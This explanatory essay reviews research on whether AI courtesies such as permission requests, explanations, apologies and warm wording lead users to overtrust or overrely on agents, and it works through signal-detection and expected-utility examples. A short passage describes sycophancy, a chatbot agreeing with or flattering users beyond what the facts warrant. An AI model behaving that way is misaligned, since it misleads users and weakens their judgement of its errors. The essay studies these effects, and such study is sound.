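# Do Permission Requests, Explanations and Apologies Make People Overtrust AI?

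## What trust, reliance and overtrust mean, and how to test for them

Many AI systems politely ask before they act, explain their recommendations and apologise after mistakes. This makes them more pleasant to use, but it may also lead people to trust them more than their competence warrants, which researchers call overtrust. Someone who overtrusts a system may fail to catch its mistakes. Psychologists and engineers worried about overtrust in autopilots and ships' navigation systems long before chatbots, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from their work.

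Permission requests show the difficulty. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, often through that person's own accounts. Companies that sell agents commonly make them pause for approval before a consequential step. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the company's agent, Work, asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service, including emails. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI makes a similar promise about its agents, to "keep important decisions in your hands".

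Suppose that such an agent drafts a reply to a client and asks its user whether to send it. She feels safer than she did with an agent that sent emails without asking. But if the draft contains the wrong price, asking her doesn't correct it. She is safer only if she reads the email before approving it, and feeling safe may make her less likely to do so.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

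*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Researchers still use this definition more than any other. People don't need to trust a machine if they have already worked out the answer themselves, or if its failure wouldn't harm them.

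Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Compliance is doing what a system asks, whether or not one trusts it. For example, a visitor who steps aside for a hospital robot out of politeness has complied with it, but may have no opinion about its competence.

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Here the term also covers too much trust in a system's intentions, as when a capable system serves somebody else's interests. In one of Lee and See's examples, the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also trust too little. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

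The matching terms for behaviour are overreliance and underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. With an agent, overreliance also includes letting it take a wrong action. Overtrust can occur without overreliance, and vice versa. A user who trusts the agent completely may still read every draft out of habit, and a user in a hurry may approve an email she has doubts about.

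### Why a higher trust rating does not show overtrust

Most studies measure trust by asking people to rate it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) also catalogue behavioural and physiological measures, but they find that researchers mostly use a small set of questionnaires and that newcomers often write their own questions without validating them. If adding an apology to a robot's script raises the average rating, the experimenter has learned something about people's attitudes, but showing overtrust takes two further steps.

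How much people say they trust an automated system is, on average, only weakly related to how much they use it or go along with it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published studies that measured both. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but those extremes came from samples of 18 and 6 people and deserve little weight. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also report that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's dependence on it.

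Trust and reliance are sometimes more closely linked. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who trusted a chatbot more at the end of a task had also overrelied on it more, with a correlation of 0.44. But they gave those ratings afterwards, and their general trust in AI beforehand was not significantly correlated with overreliance, so the session may have shaped their trust rather than the other way round. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students had low trust in AI but relied on it heavily because it was easy to reach and let them ask questions anonymously. Both results fit Lee and See's view that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", since time pressure, workload and the effort of engaging the automation also shape what people do.

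The other step is to compare how much people trust the system with how much trust it deserves. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, points out that a rise in trust ratings doesn't show that a technique is useful unless we know how trustworthy the system was. A rise from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale could mean that people now overtrust the system, but it could equally mean that people who were too sceptical of a good system now trust it more.

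The cause of the trust also matters. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system better or worse would change the trust. In the paper's example, a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because the polish does not improve its predictions. Trust that comes from a system's good manners is unwarranted for the same reason. Unwarranted trust need not be too high, however. Someone who trusts a good system because it apologised nicely can still trust it about the right amount, and this does no harm until the system gets worse.

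### The courtesies, and agreement beside them

A procedural courtesy is a considerate step in how a system deals with people that does not itself make the system more accurate. Four kinds have attracted most of the relevant research:

- Permission requests, in which a system seeks a person's approval before it acts. They can raise perceived control, the feeling of being in charge, by more or less than they raise actual control. If attention to them declines as they pile up, the result is approval fatigue.
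- Explanations, in which a system gives reasons for an output. Some are placebic: they have the form of a reason and carry no information, such as "I chose this option because it was the best one".
- Apologies after an error. They belong to trust repair, which also covers explaining the error and promising to do better.
- Polite or warm wording, where warmth means a friendly, caring tone.

Some of these behaviors do more than make the system polite. A permission request gives the user a chance to stop the action, and a good explanation may contain the detail that exposes a mistake. Either could make the user more accurate without any change to the underlying system. It is much harder to see how a friendly tone could do that.

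Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant. It changes the content of an answer and can make a right answer wrong. A chatbot can be warm and sycophantic in the same sentence, so a study that does not separate the two may blame the tone for harm caused by the agreement. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreeable answers reinforce what users already believe and so discourage them from evaluating those answers critically. If that is right, agreement could mislead people even when the tone is plain.

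### A worked example

Signal detection theory is a standard method for analysing how well people tell a signal from noise. Applied to AI, it measures how well someone distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones separately from how willing they are to accept outputs in general. Trust ratings combine the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) then used it in *Beyond AI advice* to model how people take AI advice, counting accepted right advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm.

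Take an assistant that comes in a plain version and a courteous version, with made-up figures. Users of the plain version accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Users of the courteous version accept 90% and 76%. The ability to tell right from wrong, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the plain version that is 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59. For the courteous version it is 1.28 − 0.71, or about 0.58. The two are practically the same, even though the gap between the acceptance rates has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 14. Percentages bunch up near the ceiling, and z corrects for that.

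Willingness to accept has changed a great deal. The usual measure, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, and a lower c means the user accepts answers more readily. One way to picture this is that each answer looks more or less right to the user, who accepts every answer above a certain threshold. Right answers look a little better than wrong ones on average. The courteous wording has lowered the threshold without changing how right the answers look.

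| | Plain version | Courteous version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 76% |
| Ability to tell right from wrong (d′) | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Bias (c; lower means readier to accept) | −0.55 | −0.99 |
| Correct decisions per 100, assistant right 70% of the time | 68 | 70 |
| Correct decisions per 100, assistant right 50% of the time | 60 | 57 |

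The last two rows count a decision as correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. When the assistant is right 70% of the time, users of the plain version accept 56 of the 70 right answers and reject 12 of the 30 wrong ones, for 68 correct decisions out of 100. Users of the courteous version accept 63 and reject about 7, for a total of about 70. When the assistant is right only half the time, the totals are 60 for the plain version and 57 for the courteous one. The same increase in willingness to accept answers therefore improves users' decisions if the assistant is right more than about 62% of the time, and worsens them if it is right less often.

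More acceptance is therefore not bad in itself. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. They were accepting too little, and encouraging them to accept more would probably have improved their results.

The break-even figure, though, applies only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and often they don't. If sending a bad email does five times as much harm as holding back a good one, the courteous version is a net benefit only when the agent is right at least about 89% of the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore defines overreliance as a threshold for accepting the AI's output that is too low for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too high. Even with the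 good assistant in the example, the number of wrong answers that users accept rises from 18 to about 23 per 100 answers, an increase that the total of correct decisions doesn't show.

### What a fair test looks like

A fair test of a courtesy varies it separately from the system's competence. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to one of four versions (plain and usually right, courteous and usually right, plain and often wrong, courteous and often wrong) and record which outputs they accept. Miller lists similar requirements for a study of trust: a task with a measurable outcome, a risk that participants know about, a real choice whether to rely on the machine, and a level of trustworthiness that the researchers manipulate. Researchers can lower trustworthiness by, for instance, adding random noise to a system's predictions. If people trust the degraded system as much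 as the good one, their trust depends on something other than its competence.

The most informative measure is how often people accept wrong outputs. Researchers also need to measure how often people accept right ones, because otherwise a permission request, explanation or apology that made people reject everything would look like a success. If both acceptance rates rise while d′ (how well people distinguish right outputs from wrong ones) stays the same, the courtesy has only made people more willing to accept outputs. If people reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, it has improved their judgment.

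These tests are harder to run on chatbots and agents. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a long conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects something, and that an answer can be partly right. Agreement does not prove reliance either, because the user may already have thought the same. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first and count how often they switch. Records of ordinary use are a poor substitute for an experiment. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, and counted users as accepting a claim when they carried on without visibly checking or challenging it. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that such labels do not reveal private trust. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by planting errors, such as the wrong recipient on an email, and seeing whether the user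 lets it go out.

Studies of permission requests cannot compare approval rates between an agent that asks and one that never asks, because users of the second agent have nothing to approve. Researchers can instead count the bad actions that go through in each condition, provided that users of the agent that never asks can step in some other way, such as with a stop button.

Researchers hold three competing views of what an AI system's courtesies do. One is that courtesies inflate trust, making people more willing to accept whatever a system produces, including its errors. Another is that asking permission protects people by giving them the chance and the authority to stop a bad action. The third is that the system's role and the situation matter more than its courtesies, so the same polite question may have a large effect in one setting and almost none in another.

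## The view that courtesies raise trust too far

If courtesies inflate trust, an agent that politely asks "Shall I send this?" will get more emails approved than a blunt one, including emails with the wrong price. Most of the psychology behind this claim predates chatbots and comes from research on manners, courtrooms, privacy settings and requests for bus fare. The argument is roughly that people treat machines as social partners, so they find a machine's polite request awkward to refuse. On this view, being asked also makes the process feel fair and makes people feel in control, so they are more willing to take risks, and reminding them that they can refuse makes them more likely to agree.

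### People are polite to computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that people unintentionally apply the rules of human conversation to machines. One such rule is to be kind to people who ask what we think of them. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who phones a reader to ask how she liked his book. She will probably be kinder than she would be if somebody else asked.

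Nass, Moon and Carney tested this rule on computers in 1999. In their first experiment, 30 people worked with a text-based computer and then rated its performance. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably, and their ratings varied less. The researchers found the same in a second experiment with computers that spoke.

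The view depends on this result, because a machine's courtesies can only sway people who respond to them as courtesies. But if the ratings on paper were the honest ones, people did not overtrust the computer; they had formed a lower opinion of it and were too polite to tell it so. The result also suggests that trust ratings may be too high when the chatbot being rated asks the questions.

Other experiments suggest that people are less sociable with machines than with each other. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a structured text conversation with a computer program. Participants who believed they were talking to a person did much more to build a relationship than those who knew it was a program. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. The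 machines in these experiments followed scripts, though, and people may be more polite to a chatbot that converses fluently.

### Polite requests are awkward to refuse

The standard theory of polite speech, Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), starts from the idea that everyone has "face" to protect. Face includes the wish to be liked and respected as well as the wish not to be imposed upon. A request imposes on the listener, which is why people add phrases like "if it's not too much trouble". Brown and Levinson write the seriousness of the threat as a sum:

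W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between the speaker and the listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition the request is in their culture. The larger W is, the more politely people tend to speak.

Under this theory, a permission request is deferential because it treats the decision as the listener's. A flat refusal threatens the asker's face, and it feels ruder the more considerate the request was. If users feel any of this towards an agent, some will approve an email they would rather have reread.

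That last step is an inference, because Brown and Levinson compared how people speak in English, Tamil and Tzeltal (a Mayan language) but did not measure how often polite requests succeed. Their formula suggests that polite requests may sometimes succeed less often. People save elaborate politeness for large impositions, so an unusually polite request could alert the listener that something serious is at stake. In one experiment with consent dialogs, polite wording did lower acceptance.

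### Having a say feels fair even when it changes nothing

People accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they think the procedure behind it was fair. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of research on this, which psychologists call the fair process effect. "Voice", the chance to tell one's side of the story, and dignified treatment both help make a procedure seem fair. The effect can be large. In a study of arbitration in US federal courts, litigants' decisions whether to accept an award were more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (standardised coefficient 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

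The most relevant experiment here is by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), as MacCoun describes it. Students did a task, and the experimenter decided how much work they had to do. One group had no say. A second group heard a tentative, demanding schedule, gave their opinions, and then got a schedule closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that his decision was final, invited comments anyway, listened, and calmly repeated the decision. Although the third group could not have influenced the decision, they rated the procedure as fairer and felt more in control than the group with no say.

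MacCoun worries that authorities can use this effect to pacify people while giving them little. One of his collaborators watched lawyers agree on a settlement. The plaintiff seemed likely to reject it because she wanted a proper hearing, so the judge dressed as if for a trial and let her give her account from the witness stand, with no jury or audience. She then accepted the settlement.

An agent could do something similar by asking "Anything you'd like to add?" and then sending the email it was going to send anyway. Most permission requests are not like this, however. Research on procedures distinguishes process control (influence over the evidence and arguments) from decision control (influence over the outcome). A user who can press "Don't send" has decision control, and the students in the third group had none. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a real veto is worthless, but it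 does show that feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control, which would make it hard for users to notice when a veto is not real.

Two other findings in MacCoun's review limit how far the effect should carry over to AI. One comes from fairness heuristic theory, which holds that people judge an authority by its procedures when they lack better information about it. In experiments by van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998), having a say mattered less to people who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. Courtesies should therefore influence new users most, because they haven't yet seen how often the agent makes mistakes.

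Fair treatment also affects attitudes much more than behaviour. Tyler and Huo (2002) surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. Fair treatment predicted how willingly people accepted the outcome, with a coefficient of 0.32, but the coefficient for a direct measure of compliance was only 0.06. Tyler and Huo attribute the gap to people also complying because they fear punishment. Users wouldn't fear punishment from an email agent, so the gap might be smaller there.

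### Feeling in control makes people bolder

According to some research, drivers who wear seat belts tend to drive more recklessly, which cancels part of the benefit. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein looked for the same pattern in privacy. They suspected that people who feel in control of their personal information would reveal more of it and could end up more exposed.

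In the first of three experiments, Brandimarte and colleagues invited 132 students to fill in a profile for a new campus networking site. They told some students that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a randomly chosen half. Students who faced random selection answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, against 80.8% for those who were certain of publication, even though random selection made it less likely that anyone would see their answers. The researchers' explanation is that random selection took away the feeling of control. In a second experiment, with 200 students, participants reported feeling less in control when publication was random. Telling students that faculty would also see the profiles made them less willing to answer, but the effect was smaller when publication was certain. Feeling in control of publication seems to have distracted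 them from the risk of faculty seeing their answers.

The third experiment comes closest to a permission request. The researchers asked 134 students ten yes/no questions about topics such as stealing, lying and drug use. They told one group that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. For the other students, they would publish an answer only if the student ticked a box, with either one box for the whole survey or one for each question. Students without boxes could already keep anything private by skipping the question, so the boxes added little protection. Yet compared with that group, the share of answers that students both gave and released was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box and about 36 points higher with a box for each question. Every student who saw the single box ticked it. Some of their forms also asked permission to publish their gender, age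 and country of birth, which makes people much easier to identify, and all of those students agreed.

This result is worrying for anyone who designs approval screens, but its cause is less clear. Accounting for how worried people said they were reduces the single-box effect only from 0.25 to 0.22, and the effect of a box for each question from 0.36 to 0.30. If the boxes worked by calming people's fears, both effects should have shrunk much more. Perhaps the privacy questionnaire was a crude measure of worry, or perhaps the boxes made publication look like something people normally agree to.

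The experiments also suggest a problem specific to agents. Brandimarte and colleagues distinguish control over releasing information from control over how others use it, and argue that people focus on the release because they can control it. In the same way, an agent that asks "Shall I send this?" directs attention to the sending, but the mistake may lie in an earlier step the agent took without asking, such as looking up last year's price list.

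### "But you are free to refuse"

In *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, Guéguen and Pascual (2000) sent four young people into a French mall to ask 80 passers-by for bus fare. Half of the passers-by also heard, "But you are free to accept or to refuse." Four of the 40 who heard only the request gave money (10%), compared with 19 of the 40 who heard both (47.5%). Donors who heard the extra sentence also gave more, $1.04 on average instead of $0.48, although an average of four donations isn't very reliable.

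Other researchers found the same effect many times. Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis pooled 42 studies with more than 22,000 participants, and the phrase roughly doubled the chance of a yes, according to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*. In *Free to Say No* (2017), the words "feel free to say no" made people more willing to complete a survey and to lend a stranger their phone. These findings would be awkward for permission requests, because a responsible designer would tell users that they can refuse.

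However, the evidence is much weaker than the number of studies suggests. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, pooled 52 experiments in a preregistered meta-analysis. The overall estimate was 0.44 standard deviations, a medium effect. On the same scale, the bus-fare result is about 1.2, which is very large for one short sentence. But the researchers judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the estimate was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. They also estimated that only about 6% of studies like these should reach statistical significance, when 5% would do so by chance if the technique had no effect. Pascual, who helped invent the technique, is a co-author, so the review was not hostile to it.

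Some of Guéguen's other work has also been questioned. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers, who look for errors in published data, reported problems in ten of his papers. A university investigation cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, as Retraction Watch's *Paper about "sexual intent" of women wearing red retracted* (2022) notes, but retractions followed. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from "Bust Size and Hitchhiking" author retracted* (2025) covers five more, for which the journal cited implausible methods and a lack of ethics approval, among other reasons. The bus-fare experiment is not one of the five, but it still deserves little weight. The low-risk studies are compatible with either no effect or a fairly useful one, and the technique worked best face to face, which is not how people interact with an AI agent.

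### Agreeing is not the same as misjudging

None of this research shows that courtesies make people think a machine is more accurate than it is. Participants could not make the kind of mistake that someone makes by approving a bad email. Passers-by who gave away a dollar had not made an error, and Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no objective standard" for whether their participants revealed too much. The students in the workload experiment judged fairness and control, not competence. The well-known study in which an empty reason helped people to jump a photocopier queue did not measure judgments of competence either. Only the politeness experiments had participants rate a machine's performance, and the higher ratings there look like tact.

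The evidence better supports a narrower view, that courtesies may lead people to approve an agent's mistakes without making them misjudge the agent. A user who approves the wrong price because saying no felt fussy has overrelied on the agent without overtrusting it. Apart from the politeness ratings, the experiments mostly measured whether people went along with something or how they felt about the process, and both could affect approvals without any change in beliefs about accuracy.

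Some of the findings also depend more than others on the machine seeming like a person. According to Tyler and Lind's account of the fair process effect, polite treatment matters to people because it signals their standing in a group, and the effect is usually stronger when the authority belongs to their own group. It's hard to see what standing an email agent could confer. The privacy experiments don't require the machine to seem like a person, since a tick box on a form produced their effect without any polite wording. If permission requests do lead people to approve too much, I suspect the feeling of control contributes more than the politeness.

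### What the view predicts for AI

The central prediction is that people will approve more wrong actions when a system asks politely than when it asks bluntly, even if it makes the same number of mistakes. They would also approve more right actions, because the argument gives no reason to think politeness helps them tell right actions from wrong ones.

The number of extra mistakes users would approve depends on which estimate is right. In the earlier example, users of the plain assistant accepted 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If "you're free to say no" worked on approvals of an agent's drafts as strongly as it works between people, an effect of 0.44, the overall estimate, would raise those figures to about 90% and 77%, almost the same as in the made-up courteous version. An effect of 0.11, the estimate from the low-risk studies, would raise them only to about 83% and 65%. For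 an agent that is wrong 30 times in 100, the larger effect means about five more approved mistakes and the smaller one means one or two. An experiment would need roughly 115 wrong drafts per version to have a good chance of detecting the larger effect, and about 1,700 to detect the smaller one. A small study that finds no difference would therefore be weak evidence against the view.

Each mechanism leads to more specific predictions. If awkwardness is the cause, people should refuse more often when they answer on a separate, impersonal form than when they reply to the agent itself. If people treat courtesy as a substitute for a track record, it should influence them less once they have seen the agent's error rate. If the cause is the feeling of control, a bare "Approve" button should do about as much harm as a polite request, and users of an agent that asks often should also connect more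 accounts to it and pay less attention to the steps it takes without asking. If a permission request leads users to catch more of the wrong drafts while still approving the right ones, the view is wrong about permission requests, even if it is right about politeness.

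## The view that asking permission protects people

Defenders of permission requests expect users to stop more of an agent's mistakes when it asks before acting. They also argue that some decisions belong to the user, who is entitled to make them even if the agent would decide better. This second reason would hold even if users stopped no mistakes.

### Asking because the decision is hers

When an AI agent emails a client, the email goes out under the user's name, and she has to answer for it. On this argument, the agent's developers owe her the chance to refuse, much as a surgeon owes a patient the chance to refuse an operation. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. If being asked made patients trust surgeons too much, surgeons would still have to ask, but in a way that helps patients judge.

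People who use agents seem to feel something similar. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student first. Afterwards, the students rated how much they had wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 out of 5 for the email, but between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks, which included planning a schedule and checking which file to submit for a grade. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The researchers call this feeling "delegation regret", meaning unease that the agent acted without authority even though the work was good.

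The claim that the work was good is a little shaky, because students rated the email task the least successful of the five (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others). Some may have wanted a check because the email needed one. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving 30 participants scenarios in which the agent's work was correct. Trust still fell sharply after the agent once misjudged how much independence the person wanted it to have, and returning to the preferred behaviour didn't always restore trust. Both studies suggest that people object to unauthorised work as well as to bad work, but neither can show that anyone is obliged to ask users first, since that is a moral claim.

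The consent argument is about the person affected, who often isn't the user. An agent that asks its user before forwarding a client's details to a supplier has not asked the client. Similarly, asking the wearer of AI glasses for permission to record does not get consent from bystanders. When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) and Meta had members of the public discuss AI glasses, participants worried about bystanders who might not want to be recorded.

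Consent also requires understanding. If a user approves an email without reading it, the agent's makers can point out that she authorised it, but she hasn't really decided to send it. Under this argument, requests must therefore be understandable, which is compatible with the claim that they inflate trust.

### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public opinion on AI, surveyed people in August 2025 about AI in high-stakes settings such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting, even if asking makes them slower. The project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives the sample size as 1,032. In a reply to a reader, the project described the sample as stratified and representative, with participants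 from around 70 countries. But it runs its surveys through Prolific, an online panel, as its *Global Dialogues* page explains, so they probably miss people who are rarely online.

The project paraphrases its question instead of quoting it, which matters because people's answers depend on what they are comparing a permission request with. For example, 319 Americans took part in the November 2025 forum on AI glasses. After discussion, only 16.0% supported glasses that decide for themselves what to record, while 46.0% supported glasses that choose what to record but "interrupt my experience to ask me for permission first" and 85.5% supported glasses that "only capture when I specifically direct it". The word "interrupt" may have put some people off the second option.

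A separate forum that month brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Both the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) report that participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it with safeguards such as final approval by the user. People usually interpret this as public demand for permission requests. It also fits the opposing view that feeling in control makes people bolder, since the promise of a veto made participants more willing to hand over risky tasks. The forum did not test how well they would use that veto.

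People bring up approval less often when nobody suggests it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks and asked those who wanted any automation to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for the person. That is far below eight in ten, though it probably underestimates how many people want such control, because in 66.2% of answers people asked the AI to help, suggest or work alongside them, which often leaves the decision with the person.

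Many people also choose to stop permission requests once they start. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, call permissions "indispensable" for meaningful control, but argue that constant interruptions would defeat the purpose of an agent. They had 205 participants decide what data a simulated assistant could share. About 95% chose automatic sharing at least once, according to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*. Participants chose "share always" more often for entertainment (56%) than for finance (22%). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting people.

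Together, the surveys support asking about important actions much more strongly than asking about everything. Wu and colleagues' solution is a program that predicts what each user would permit, and it was right 85.1% of the time. It would save a lot of questions, but even when its prediction is correct, the user has not given permission.

### When a question is worth its cost

There is also a mathematical case for asking, which predates today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that analysed the email its user was reading and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and try to fill in an appointment. The rule for deciding when to ask had nothing to do with politeness, although Horvitz wanted LookOut to have the manner of a "courteous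 butler". If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then

EU(act) = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same shape. Horvitz puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, but any consistent scale leads to the same choices. Suppose that a wanted action is worth 10, an unwanted one costs 50, a question costs 2 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the user always answers correctly, asking leads to the action only when she wants it, so

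EU(act) = 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

EU(ask) = 10p − 2

The agent should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.96, and act without asking when p is above 0.96. At p = 0.9, acting is worth 4 and asking is worth 7. An agent that had no way to ask should still act at p = 0.9, but one in ten of its actions would then be unwanted.

At the upper limit, the harm a question prevents on average, 50(1 − p), equals the harm of asking, which is 2. If the harm from an unwanted action were 500, the agent should ask unless it was more than 99.6% sure. If the user could easily undo the action, so that the harm was only 5, being 60% sure would be enough to go ahead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb: irreversible actions such as sending emails always warrant approval, and reversible ones such as reading files generally don't. If the harm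 from an unwanted action is 50 but the user is concentrating on something else, so that the harm of asking rises to 5, the range of p in which asking is best shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.9.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, extend this kind of reasoning to one person who oversees several agents. Each agent can ask her for missing information, search for it, or work on other parts of its task. Asking her a question may also delay the answer that another agent is waiting for. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking of questions based on each agent's situation alone is always optimal. In their simulations, a method that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

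Horvitz's rule and the consent argument conflict when an agent is nearly certain. Under the rule, at p = 0.97 the agent should send the email without asking, even though the decision to send it still belongs to the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also scores actions by adding up benefits and costs, but it does not treat missing authorisation as a cost that a large enough benefit can outweigh. A designer who agrees would use the sum only to choose among actions the user has already authorised, perhaps through a standing instruction such as "always confirm meetings with my own team".

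### A rare question works as a warning

Suppose that 10% of the actions an agent considers are harmful, and that it asks permission for 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 actions, it asks about 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, 125 in total. When this agent asks, there is a 64% chance (80 out of 125) that the action is harmful. If it asked about all 1,000, the chance would be only 10%, and the user would learn nothing from being asked.

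With the same values as before, approving an action is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in six. A user who can't judge the actions herself should therefore approve everything from the agent that always asks and refuse everything from the agent that asks selectively. Approving without reading can be a sensible policy, rather than laziness, when requests are constant and nearly all of them are harmless. For a user who can judge, a 64% chance of harm is a good reason to slow down and read. On this view, well-placed requests should make people more careful, whereas if courtesies inflate trust, people should approve more.

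The table compares four policies over 1,000 actions, using the same values and counting every harmful action as unwanted.

| Policy | Questions asked | Chance of harm when it asks | Total value if the user judges perfectly | Total value if the user approves everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 0 | – | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 10% | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Ask selectively | 125 | 64% | 7,750 | 3,750 |
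| Drop those 125 actions without asking | 0 | – | 7,550 | 7,550 |

If the user judges perfectly, asking selectively is better than always asking. It lets through 20 harmful actions that she never sees, which adds 1,000 to the total loss, but it spares her 875 questions, which would have added 1,750. If she approves everything, asking selectively also does far less damage than always asking.

The last row complicates the argument, however, because an agent that silently dropped the 125 suspect actions would do almost as well as one that asked a perfect judge about them, and much better than one that asked a careless user. Most of the benefit comes from the agent's ability to pick out its own harmful actions, and the example assumes that it is very good at this. Its d′, the measure of how well someone tells right from wrong, is about 2.5, compared with 0.59 for the users of the plain assistant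 in the earlier example. If the agent asked about only 30% of harmful actions and 5% of the rest, 40% of the actions it asked about would be harmful. An agent also can't selectively ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect, and one that took the price from last year's list may be quite confident that it is right.

Many agents instead decide when to ask based on the type of action. Mistral's, for example, asks before sending any email. The user learns from such a request that the action is consequential, but little about whether this particular email is wrong. The request may be a good reason to read carefully the first time, but it is a weaker reason by the fiftieth harmless email.

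### The user has to pay attention and be able to judge

Apart from the claim that users are owed a say, the argument that asking permission protects people assumes that whoever answers pays attention and can judge the action. Wang and colleagues state this explicitly in their model, where people's answers are always correct. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but the results are sensitive to it.

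If a user approves everything, asking has the same result as acting, with an extra penalty of 2. At p = 0.9, even a user who approves every wanted action has to stop more than 40% of the unwanted ones before asking beats acting. The users of the plain assistant, who accepted 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, would stop exactly 40% of the unwanted actions and also reject 20% of the wanted ones. For users like them, asking is not the best choice at any value of p. The agent should do nothing when p is below about 0.83 and act without asking when it is above that. Whether asking is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how many dangerous requests real users catch, which only experiments can measure.

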